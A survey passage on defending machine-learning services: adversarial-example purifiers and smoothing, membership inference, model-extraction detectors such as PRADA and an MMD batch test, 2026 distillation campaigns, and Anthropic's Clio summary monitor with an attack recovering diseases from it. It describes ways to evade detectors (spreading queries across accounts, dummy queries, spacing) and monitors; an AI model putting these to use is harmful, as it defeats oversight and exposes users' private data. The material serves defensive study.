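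A second network, the regenerator, then restores some of the lost detail. It learns to produce pictures that look like the originals and get similar responses from the surrogate, whether or not someone has attacked them. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks:

| Pictures | No defence | Wavelet cleaning | Cleaning and regenerator |
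|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 82.58% | 77.92% | 73.77% |
| attacked through a half-size surrogate | 11.65% | 34.02% | 50.63% |
| attacked through a surrogate of the same design as the target | 8.55% | 21.34% | 40.56% |

This test is harder than the six attacks above because the attacker copied the classifier and its defence together. Better copies produced stronger attacks, and accuracy fell to 29.48% when the attacker's surrogate was a ResNet-18, the same design as the defender's. Another copying method, which needs only hard labels, also produced stronger attacks than the one in the table.

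However, Nayak and colleagues tested only transfer attacks. An attacker querying the defended service directly could look for broad changes to the input that survive the wavelet step, much as Xue and colleagues did when attacking encrypted classifiers.

Honest customers lose almost nine percentage points of accuracy. An owner who can retrain the classifier may get more protection by training it on adversarial examples. In the tests by Krone and colleagues described earlier, a network trained this way withstood even an attacker with full access on 82% of CIFAR-10 pictures, at the same budget. The classifiers were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a classifier is considerably less secure when its defender has no access to the model.

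### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

None of the defences so far can guarantee that a particular picture is safe, but randomised smoothing can, within limits. It classifies many noisy copies of the picture and returns the most common label. Because the attacker can change the picture only slightly, the noisy copies before and after the change largely overlap, so the vote can't change very much.

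Suppose the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.5, and that 90% of noisy copies of the cat picture come out as "cat" and 10% as "dog". For Gaussian noise, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where p_A and p_B are the shares of the top two labels, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

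No change with a Euclidean length below 0.64 can alter the label. At half that length, the share of "cat" votes could fall as low as 74%, and at 0.64 it could fall to 50%. The defender has to estimate the shares from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

A radius of 0.64 is small compared with the usual limit of 8/255 per value, which allows changes of length up to about 1.7. With the same noise, more than 99.9% of the copies would have to be classified as "cat" for the guarantee to cover changes that large. More noise widens the radius for a given vote, but it also makes the copies harder to classify.

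### Smoothing a copy of the classifier

*Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents DUCD, a method that trains a surrogate on the target's raw outputs, or logits, and applies smoothing to the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, training took 20 million queries, which would cost $30,000 at $1.50 per thousand. The surrogate was almost as accurate as the target, at 93.01% compared with 93.15%.

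The smoothed surrogate is a complete classifier and can classify customers' pictures itself. Li, Wu and colleagues also suggest using it as a filter that passes only certified pictures to the original classifier. But the guarantee covers only the surrogate's label, so if the original's label is the one returned, an attacker may still find a certified picture that the original misclassifies.

DUCD did well against attacks limited by Euclidean distance. As the permitted change grew, these attacks succeeded on up to 90% of pictures without the defence, but on less than 20% with it, even when the attacker had full access. Attacks with an ℓ∞ limit still succeeded almost every time, except when the surrogate was trained on CIFAR-10.1, a slightly different set of pictures. Success then fell below 50%, but Li, Wu and colleagues think the mismatch between datasets may simply have weakened the attack.

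The paper nevertheless reports strong guarantees for the ℓ∞ norm, including 64.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. This is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1, because every picture is then within 0.5 of a plain mid-grey one. Guarantees for both a cat picture and a dog picture would give the grey picture two labels. At most one class could therefore have guarantees that large, which limits certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%. The reported figures are almost the same as those for Euclidean distance, which suggests a mistake in measuring the radius.

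"Privacy-preserving" has two meanings in this paper. The owner doesn't have to reveal the model's parameters or architecture, and the surrogate reveals less about who was in the training data. A membership inference attack was correct about 57% of the time against the original and 52% against the surrogate, compared with 50% for guessing. With a surrogate trained on different data, the figure fell below 51%.

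The first meaning is rather narrow, because the defender ends up with a copy that performs almost exactly like the original. The second holds only if the surrogate answers customers in place of the original, and the attack was hardly better than guessing to begin with. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues designed stronger attacks in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023) and found that training a copy on a model's outputs gives only limited privacy by itself.

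### Diffusion purifiers

Newer purifiers use a diffusion model instead of a copy of the classifier. A diffusion model is an image generator that turns noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The purifier adds noise to the incoming picture, which should drown out the adversarial change, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. The defender needs a diffusion model for the kind of picture being classified but none of the classifier's answers, which makes this the most private defence in this section for the classifier's owner.

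Early tests overstated how well these purifiers work. An attacker with full access wants the gradient through the whole cleaning process, which can involve dozens of steps and more memory than researchers had. A common shortcut is to treat the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this shortcut works fairly well for simple filters but badly for diffusion purifiers, which alter even ordinary pictures considerably.

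Later researchers found ways to calculate the full gradient. *ADBM* (2024) used it against DiffPure, a widely studied diffusion purifier, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 90.49% on ordinary pictures to 45.83% under attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weaker purifier with only nine diffusion steps. By a worst-case measure, the classifier still labelled 14.1% of 64 pictures correctly. That attack took two high-end graphics processors two days, or about an hour and a half of processor time per picture, so the purifier did at least make attacks require a lot of computation.

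The purifiers also seem to work differently from how their designers intended. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against attackers who knew the random numbers the purifier would use. It concluded that the protection comes mainly from randomness, which hides the best direction of attack, and that the purifiers are poor at removing adversarial changes.

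That makes repeated attempts a serious problem, as in Ali and colleagues' tests of detectors. A picture that gets through the purifier 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) both criticise earlier tests for overlooking this. Fixing the randomness for each picture, as described in the previous section, would stop exact repeats but not slightly altered ones.

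Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes broad, smooth changes, which look more natural to a diffusion model and are harder for it to remove. When *TARO* (2026) ran this attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy with two standard diffusion purifiers fell to 0.0%. The new purifier that *TARO* introduces held up substantially better. The attack limits changes by how similar the pictures look rather than by a fixed cap on each pixel value, so these results aren't comparable with DiffPure's 45.83%.

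Cleaning methods that need less computation also do badly against an attacker who knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents that read web-shop pages from screenshots. Against attackers who didn't know about the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When attackers took the defence into account, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%, respectively.

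The adaptive attacks on purifiers mostly use gradients, which an attacker limited to queries doesn't have. That attacker could train a surrogate of the classifier, put a public diffusion model in front of it, and prepare the attack on that combination. How well this would work depends on how closely the two models match the real classifier and purifier. A purifier trained privately on an owner's unusual pictures would be harder to imitate, but the owner would probably have to share some of those pictures with the defender to train it.

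## Do defences protect or expose the people in the training data?

A query store can expose the people who send queries. The people whose data trained the classifier face a different risk, membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a person's data was in the training set. If a hospital trained the classifier on its patients' scans, for example, an attacker who learns that someone's scan was in the training set also learns that they were a patient there. Some defences against adversarial examples increase this risk.

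### Guessing who was in the training set

Classifiers tend to give higher confidence scores to pictures they were trained on than to new ones. In the simplest form of membership inference, an attacker who already has a picture sends it to the classifier and reads the score for its true class. If the score is above a threshold, the attacker guesses that the picture was in the training set.

Suppose the attacker tests 1,000 training pictures ("members") and 1,000 others, and flags as a member any picture that scores above 0.99. If 800 members and 650 others score above this threshold, the attacker is right about 800 members and 350 others, an accuracy of 57.5%. Only 55% of the flagged pictures are members, so a flag is weak evidence that any one person's picture was in the training data.

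Another attack might flag only 80 members and one non-member. Its overall accuracy is lower, at 54%, but it is much worse for those 80 people because almost every flag is correct. Researchers therefore now prefer to report the true positive rate (the share of members found) at a low false positive rate. This attack has a true positive rate of 8% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

An attack can have high accuracy but identify few members of the training set at a low false positive rate. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, compared seven attacks on CIFAR-100. A simple confidence threshold was 75.6% accurate, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it found only 0.08% of members, slightly fewer than random guessing would. LiRA, a stronger attack, was only slightly more accurate, at 80.3%, but found 25.7% of members at the same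 false positive rate.

LiRA works better because it accounts for how difficult each picture is. The attacker trains many models similar to the target, half with the picture and half without it. Suppose models trained on an unusual cat picture typically give it a score of 0.95, while the others give it 0.40. LiRA converts each score p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives 2.94 and −0.41, and fits a bell curve around each value. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, a target score of 0.93, which converts to 2.59, is about 80 times as likely when the picture was in the training set as when it was not. For an easy picture that scores 0.99 either way, the score reveals almost nothing about whether the picture was in the training set.

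Attacks are still improving. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents one for attackers who must train their models before they know which pictures they will test. It uses the models' behaviour on similar pictures. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) increases the true positive rate at 1% false positives more than tenfold but needs access to the model's internals, so keeping the parameters secret still gives the people in the training data some protection.

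### Why adversarial training can expose people

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to withstand small changes. For each training picture, the provider looks for the altered copy within the perturbation budget that the classifier handles worst, and then trains on that copy with the correct label. In symbols, it chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average over the training pictures of

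max L(x + δ, y; θ), over all changes δ within the budget,

where L measures the classifier's error on a picture x with label y.

The classifier now has to be right about a whole region around each training picture, not just the picture, so each picture has more influence on where the border between classes runs. If the classifier learns these regions one by one instead of learning a general rule, it will resist changes to training pictures much better than changes to new ones.

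Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 96.1% of attacked training pictures but only 46.6% of attacked test pictures. An attacker could therefore alter a picture and guess that it was in the training set if the network still classified it correctly, and that it was not otherwise. If half the pictures came from the training set, the attacker would guess correctly about 75% of the time, the average of 96.1% for training pictures and 53.4% for test pictures.

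### What Song and colleagues found

Song and colleagues tested three kinds of adversarial training and three verified methods, which train the classifier to minimise a calculated upper limit on its error within the budget. They used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Yale Face, a set of photographs of 38 people under different lighting. Their attacks applied a threshold to the classifier's confidence on the original picture, on an adversarially altered copy, or in the worst case calculated by a verified method. The table gives the accuracy of the best attack in each case. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

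| Training | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| adversarial, standard (PGD) | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| adversarial, distributional | 64.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| adversarial, difference-based | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| verified, duality | 64.5% | 50.6% | not tested |
| verified, abstract interpretation | 67.1% | 50.8% | not tested |
| verified, interval bounds | 76.1% | 52.7% | not tested |

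Classifiers trained with larger perturbation budgets leaked more about their training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack's accuracy rose from 66.5% with a budget of 2/255 to 75.7% with 8/255. Song and colleagues also removed 60 pictures from the training set, ten at a time, and retrained the classifier after each removal. Removing pictures changed the classifier's confidence in them more with adversarial training than with ordinary training, which supports the explanation that individual pictures have more influence on an adversarially trained classifier.

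Song and colleagues conclude that all six methods increase the risk, but on Fashion-MNIST the verified methods leaked less than ordinary training. They attribute this to poor learning, since these classifiers correctly classified only 75% to 90% of their own training pictures. When they trained a network on a fifth of CIFAR-10, few enough pictures for it to learn well, the duality method raised the attack's accuracy from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%.

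The table also overstates the risk from someone who can only send queries. Song and colleagues used the classifier's gradients to make the altered copies, and chose the threshold that worked best on the pictures they were testing. An attack using only the scores for unaltered pictures still reached 74.9% against standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but only 61.7% on Yale Face and 58.3% on Fashion-MNIST, which is barely above the 57.1% for ordinary training there.

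### What later tests confirmed and corrected

Li, Li and colleagues used LiRA to repeat the comparison, assuming an attacker who could only send queries and read scores. For each training method, they trained 128 networks on random halves of the data. Two of the four adversarial methods included adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also makes the classifier less sensitive to small changes in its parameters. In the table, "robust accuracy" is the share of pictures classified correctly under a strong attack with a budget of 8/255, and "members found" is the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate.

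| Training | CIFAR-10: robust accuracy | CIFAR-10: members found | CIFAR-100: robust accuracy | CIFAR-100: members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0% | 8.2% | 0% | 34.2% |
| standard (PGD) | 38.8% | 23.8% | 16.9% | 68.6% |
| TRADES (difference-based) | 45.2% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 60.2% |
| AWP | 45.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% | 39.9% |
| TRADES with AWP | 48.8% | 12.4% | 23.3% | 57.5% |

Every adversarial method exposed more members than ordinary training, as Song and colleagues had found. But more robust methods did not always leak more. AWP was more robust than standard adversarial training on both datasets and exposed far fewer members. On CIFAR-10, it leaked so little more than ordinary training that the difference may be due to chance. For a given method, though, a larger training budget tended to increase the leak.

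This suggests that the leak comes largely from robustness that doesn't carry over to new pictures. Song and colleagues also found some evidence for this when they added a training penalty that kept the classifier's outputs similar for altered and unaltered pictures. On Yale Face, the penalty raised accuracy on attacked test pictures from 77.6% to 88.5% and lowered the membership attack's accuracy from 68.8% to 63.1%. *DeMem* (2024) proposes another way to reduce memorisation during adversarial training.

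### Does private training make a classifier easier to fool?

A provider can instead train the classifier with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. The usual method is DP-SGD. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) calls it the state of the art and says Google and Meta have used it.

At each training step, the provider calculates how each picture would change the parameters. It shrinks any change longer than a limit C to length C, adds the changes together, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C. For example, if C is 1 and an unusual picture would cause a change of length 20, the provider shrinks that change to length 1. The limit restricts how much any one picture can affect the step, and the noise hides whether that picture was in the training data.

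Single pictures can no longer bend the border between classes, which may make the classifier harder to fool. But the noise can also make the border more irregular and bring it closer to ordinary pictures, so that a smaller change is enough to fool the classifier.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) tested two small networks on MNIST digits, one based on LeNet (an early image network) and one custom design. The table shows how often the Boundary Attack, which needs only predicted labels, succeeded with a Euclidean perturbation budget of 1 or 2.

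| Training | LeNet, budget 1 | LeNet, budget 2 | Custom, budget 1 | Custom, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 27.5% | 79.4% | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| private, σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 38.5% | 75.7% | 21.6% | 70.9% |
| private, σ = 3, C = 1 | 40.9% | 76.3% | 26.0% | 74.1% |
| private, σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 57.2% | 89.3% | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| private, σ = 3, C = 10 | 91.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% | 100% |

Most private settings made the networks easier to fool, but C mattered more than privacy. The noise grows in proportion to C, so the strength of the guarantee depends on σ, not C. With σ = 1.3, the custom network had the same guarantee at both values of C, but the larger C raised the attack's success rate with a budget of 1 from 21.6% to 86.9%. A larger C permits bigger training steps, so poor tuning may have caused part of this increase. With C = 1 and a budget of 2, the private networks were slightly harder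 to fool than the ordinary ones.

Boenisch and colleagues also explain why some private networks had looked robust in earlier work. Against the custom network with C = 10 and σ of 2 or 3, a gradient-based attack stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached a 100% success rate. But the Boundary Attack fooled these networks more easily than any of the others. Many of their gradients were zero and others were extremely large, so the gradient-based attack had little useful information to follow. This effect, called gradient masking, gives no protection against someone attacking through an interface, who never sees the gradients.

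(*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, a 2025 paper, cites Boenisch and colleagues for a rise in membership inference from 19% to 95%. Those figures match their success rates for the Boundary Attack, which is a different risk.)

Theory gives some support to the pessimistic view. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, DP-SGD tends to increase a network's error on adversarial examples. It suggests that this happens because the network learns irrelevant patterns from the noise, and because the noise makes the parameters grow, which amplifies small changes to the input.

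However, Bu and Zhang found that private training can produce robust classifiers with the right settings. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses differential privacy to prove guarantees against attackers who tamper with both the training data and the inputs. Its private training used C = 1, the value that did the least harm in tests by Boenisch and colleagues. Private training therefore doesn't have to make a classifier easy to fool, but a provider should test the classifier with attacks that use only its answers.

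### Which defences work against each other

Vasisht Duddu, Sebastian Szyller and N. Asokan collected side effects like these in a 2023 survey, a different *SoK* paper from the survey of attacks cited earlier. They suggest that most of these effects come from how much each defence makes a model overfit or memorise its training data. The table lists the effects from their survey that are most relevant here.

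| Defence | Fooling the classifier | Membership inference | Copying the model | Gaps in accuracy between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training | harder | easier | easier | wider |
| private training | mostly easier | harder | not studied | wider |
| removing unusual training records | harder | easier | not studied | wider |
| training for equal treatment of groups | easier | easier | not studied | narrower |
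| explaining each answer | easier | easier | easier | mixed evidence |

Removing the unusual records that a model memorises most strongly exposes other people, because the retrained model memorises their records instead. With private training, small groups lose the most accuracy and also get weaker privacy in practice.

Combining adversarial and private training is the obvious answer, but it takes much more time and memory. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* explains that this is because adversarial training creates several altered copies of each record. The provider must also account for how much of the privacy budget each copy uses.

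### Hiding membership in the scores

A provider can avoid retraining by changing what the service returns. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, point out that many membership attackers use a classifier of their own to judge the scores, and that this classifier can be fooled too. MemGuard turns the scores into an adversarial example against it:

1. The provider trains its own membership classifier, because it can't see the attacker's.
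2. For each query, it looks for a small change to the scores that makes this classifier's guess about 50:50. The top label must stay the same and the scores must still add up to one.
3. It applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a set limit.

Suppose the true scores are cat 0.98, dog 0.015 and fox 0.005, and the altered ones are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The changes add up to 0.26. If the limit on the average change is 0.13, the provider can return the altered scores half the time. As with random noise, it would have to make the same choice whenever someone submitted the same picture again.

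MemGuard doesn't help if the labels alone reveal membership. An attacker can use HopSkipJump to find the smallest change that alters a picture's label. Training pictures usually need a bigger change, because training has pushed the model's decision boundary away from them. *PrivMon* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites a label-only attack that was right about membership 89.2% of the time on CIFAR-100, compared with 83% to 88% for attacks that used scores. Returning only hard labels is therefore not enough to hide membership. Adversarial training may help this attack, because it pushes the boundary further from training pictures than from new ones.

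### Watching for membership attacks

Label-only membership attacks, like searches for adversarial examples, send many near-copies of an input, and PrivMon detects the attacks by looking for these near-copies. It describes each query by its features in AlexNet, a public image network. These features, like the embeddings in Chen, Carlini and Wagner's 2019 detector, are meant to change little when an attacker shifts or rotates the picture. Ko and colleagues say that shifts and rotations can defeat Blacklight.

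PrivMon then sorts the features into groups with a hash that tends to give similar pictures the same code. It applies the 2019 detector's nearest-neighbour test only within the matching group, which is faster than searching the whole record. The service can refuse flagged queries or return a random label.

Ko and colleagues report that PrivMon detected attacks after the first two queries. It separated attack queries from harmless ones almost perfectly when the attacker searched for the border. It was less reliable when the attacker shifted or rotated the picture, scoring 87% to 95%, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 69% to 92% against attacks that reconstruct a typical face of someone in the training data. Private training is a poor substitute against these reconstruction attacks because it limits what the classifier learns from any one picture, and the classifier can learn a face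 from many.

To do this, PrivMon has to keep recent queries from the whole stream, or at least their features, along with the hashes. Ko and colleagues recommend storing the latest 5,000 queries. At a million queries a day, that is about seven minutes of traffic, so a thief would find much less than in a store that the provider clears daily.

An attacker who needs only a few queries can also space them out more easily to avoid detection. Ko and colleagues calculate that an attacker who needs 50,000 queries would take 250 days to keep them all at least 5,000 queries apart. But one of the attacks they tested uses only five copies of a picture, the original and four versions shifted by one pixel, and would take about half an hour at the same spacing. The attacker could also fill the gaps with tests of other people's pictures. Ko and colleagues report that simple extensions to PrivMon weaken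 adaptive attacks or make them take too long.

PrivMon also assumes that the service returns only labels. If the service returns scores, a membership attack may need only one query per picture, so there would be no near-copies for PrivMon to find.

PrivMon therefore protects the people in the training data by keeping a record of the people who send queries. Its refusals could create the same side channel as Blacklight's, though that channel would cover only the last few minutes of queries. PrivMon doesn't need the model owner's cooperation, so an outside firm could run it, but that firm would see every customer's picture.

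## How do AI providers and the law weigh detection against privacy?

AI providers now report model extraction more than any other query attack. Detectors for it also look for patterns across many queries, and they usually protect the model's owner by keeping records on the people who send those queries.

### How PRADA tests distances

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) expected the distances between an honest customer's pictures to roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), as distances between random points in a box nearly do. People copying a model often send synthetic pictures at distances they have chosen, which distorts the curve. One early attack changes every value in a picture by 0.1. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 values, so each altered copy lies about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from its original, and hundreds of copies produce a spike at 2.8.

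For each new query, PRADA finds the nearest stored picture that the same customer sent and that the classifier put in the same class. After more than 100 queries, it discards extreme distances and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test to the rest:

W = (Σ aᵢ × d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)².

Here d₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in order of size, d̄ is their average, and the aᵢ are constants derived from the bell curve. W is close to 1 when the distances fit the curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold.

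With a threshold of 0.96 on MNIST, PRADA detected one attack after 120 queries and another after 130. Both had switched from natural pictures to synthetic ones at query 100. PRADA took 5,560 queries to detect an attack that began with random noise. None of the simulated honest customers set off an alarm. On traffic signs, one attack went undetected until Juuti and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.94, which caused many false alarms when a simulated car photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached.

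An attacker who knows the threshold can add dummy queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes at least three to ten times as many dummy queries as attack queries. Using several accounts is simpler, because PRADA examines each customer separately.

PRADA also stores the pictures themselves. It skips those very close to earlier ones, but it still stored 3,025 of the 6,000 traffic-sign pictures sent by a simulated customer.

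SEAT, a 2021 detector, compares the embeddings of queries instead. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), SEAT's encoder is adversarially trained to recognise similar queries. This can help detect someone copying a model, because their queries often resemble each other in ways that honest customers' queries don't.

### Why varied queries are harder to flag

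Both detectors are designed for attackers who send related pictures. The Knockoff attack described earlier sends ordinary photographs of unrelated things, and the distances between them look much like those between an honest customer's pictures. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated this attack by sending CIFAR-100 pictures to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and concluded that PRADA is unsuitable for detecting such attacks.

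Other designs look at what the queries contain. *FDINet* (2023) compares the classifier's features for each query with those of known reference pictures, and uses the differences to link accounts that work together. *SAME* (2023) scores queries by how well an autoencoder can rebuild them, so it doesn't need a history of what each customer sent. But a detector that looks for unusual pictures is less likely to catch an attacker who sends realistic ones.

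Language models make the problem harder, because a question about medicine looks the same whether the sender wants the answer or wants to train a copy. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore test 1,500 queries at a time. They turn each query into an embedding and compare the whole batch with past harmless queries, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

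MMD² = (average similarity within the past queries) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

If the averages are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55, the result is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.20. It would be about zero if both sets came from the same mixture of topics. The provider sets the threshold by comparing harmless batches with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

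The table shows how often three detectors flagged a batch, depending on what share of its queries came from an attacker. Liu, Guo and Dong adapted PRADA and SEAT to text, so the table doesn't test the original designs.

| Detector | No attack queries | 5% | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
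| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The harmless queries in each test mostly came from a single dataset, such as film reviews or news stories. Real traffic is more mixed and changes from week to week, which would probably cause more false alarms. On a large service, an attacker's share of traffic could also be far below 5%.

This method intrudes fairly little on privacy, since the reference pool can consist of embeddings with no names attached. But an alarm only shows that something is wrong with a batch of 1,500 queries, so the provider has to find out which accounts sent them before it can act.

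### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published two accounts of large campaigns to copy models through distillation, a method companies routinely use on their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

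The campaigns in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, were much larger:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 on the busiest days |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |
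| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

A detector that examines each account separately would struggle when requests are spread across many accounts. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in the ten-day period. If it spread them evenly, each account sent about 56, too few for PRADA, which makes its first test only after 100. Alibaba was less careful and sent nearly 3 million requests on its busiest days, or about 850 per account.

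Most of the signals that linked the accounts had little to do with the content of the queries. In February, Anthropic listed network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, along with reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Content was also a signal, since hundreds of accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times.

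A provider can therefore do much of this work without storing pictures or prompts, but it has to know a lot about who its customers are. Anthropic can now require people to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Anonymous tokens, described earlier, would hide most of the signals it relied on.

Many of the accounts belonged to resellers, and one network with over 20,000 accounts mixed copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Banning such an account can cut off people who had no part in the copying.

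Those people also lost privacy to the resellers and the laboratories. According to Anthropic, some resellers recorded conversations without their users' knowledge and sold them as training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, probably without telling them, and Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude. The material included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. Anthropic's investigators evidently read some of it, since the September report describes individual users' work, including that of an engineer who had revealed live passwords.

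These accounts come from a company that competes with those it accuses. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that the three companies named in February had not replied to requests for comment. But other American laboratories have made similar claims. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google documented similar attempts to copy its Gemini models.

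### The US accusation

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and consider it likely that the Chinese government knew.

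The public evidence is weaker on how much the copying helped, which the agencies infer mainly from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. Some dates also don't fit. The list of models that DeepSeek supposedly copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 dates from early 2025, so those two models could only have helped with later versions.

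The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique in AI research, but they object to its use for extracting restricted capabilities on an industrial scale. This copying may have been only one of several reasons for the companies' progress.

The agencies recommend three responses, and each affects ordinary customers. Providers should watch for unusual behaviour, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They should subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, which would leave a wrongly suspected customer with worse answers and no warning. They should also share information with other model providers, cloud companies and resellers, so one company's record of a customer could lead another company to suspect them.

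### What providers keep

Providers usually promise to delete queries after a fixed period, with exceptions for misuse. OpenAI's 2025 terms for developers said it normally kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Google's period for its Gemini developer service was 55 days. Anthropic's 2025 policy for consumer products allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems had flagged them, and to keep the resulting safety scores for up to seven years.

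Some business customers get a zero-retention contract, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers after responding. Even under these contracts, in 2025 OpenAI could keep an uploaded picture for human review if a scan suggested that it showed child sexual abuse, and Anthropic kept the results of its safety checks.

A contract like this protects a hospital's patients from a thief or a curious employee at the provider, but it removes the query history that a stateful detector needs. A provider could still compare queries in working memory and delete them within minutes, but this would catch only fast attacks. Even a 30-day log would have covered only about a third of Alibaba's campaign at any one time.

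AI providers face growing pressure to retain more data. Anthropic lists abuse of zero-retention access among the ways state-linked researchers have evaded its controls. It concludes that safe access to its models for advanced biology requires retaining some data and checking the customer's institution. This argument is strongest for that kind of work, where a single customer could do great harm, and doesn't easily extend to a service that labels holiday photographs.

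### Monitoring through summaries

A provider can also study how people use a model without having staff read individual conversations. Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, for this purpose. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe its four main steps:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details.
2. The system groups similar descriptions and drops small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations or too few users.
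3. Another model writes a title and a two-sentence summary of each group.
4. A final model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and summaries graded 3 or higher pass.

"Privacy-preserving" here means that people who read the summaries shouldn't learn about individual users. Anthropic still has the conversations, and the first step has to process them in full.

Summaries can reveal that thousands of conversations follow the same odd template, as in a copying campaign, but they help little against a short search for an adversarial example. An attack with 39 queries would fall below the 50-conversation minimum, and a longer attack by one person could still fall short of the minimum number of users. These minimums protect individuals' privacy but also hide individual attackers, much as a noisy threshold does in a shared query store.

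*Clio* (2024) identifies two remaining risks in the system. Personal details might slip through several steps if the models make related mistakes, and a summary might reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anyone in it. Anthropic audits the protections regularly. In August 2026 it reported that outside testers could not identify any user during a pilot that gave external researchers access.

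Annamalai and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they tested attacks on their own copy of Clio. They ran it on invented medical conversations mixed with real chats, and assumed the attacker could add conversations to the data and read the resulting summaries. The attacker also knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases. In the most successful case, the attacker recovered the disease from 65% of the target conversations, with almost no wrong answers. The automatic privacy check missed serious leaks, though fewer conversations were vulnerable when the system processed 100,000 at a time.

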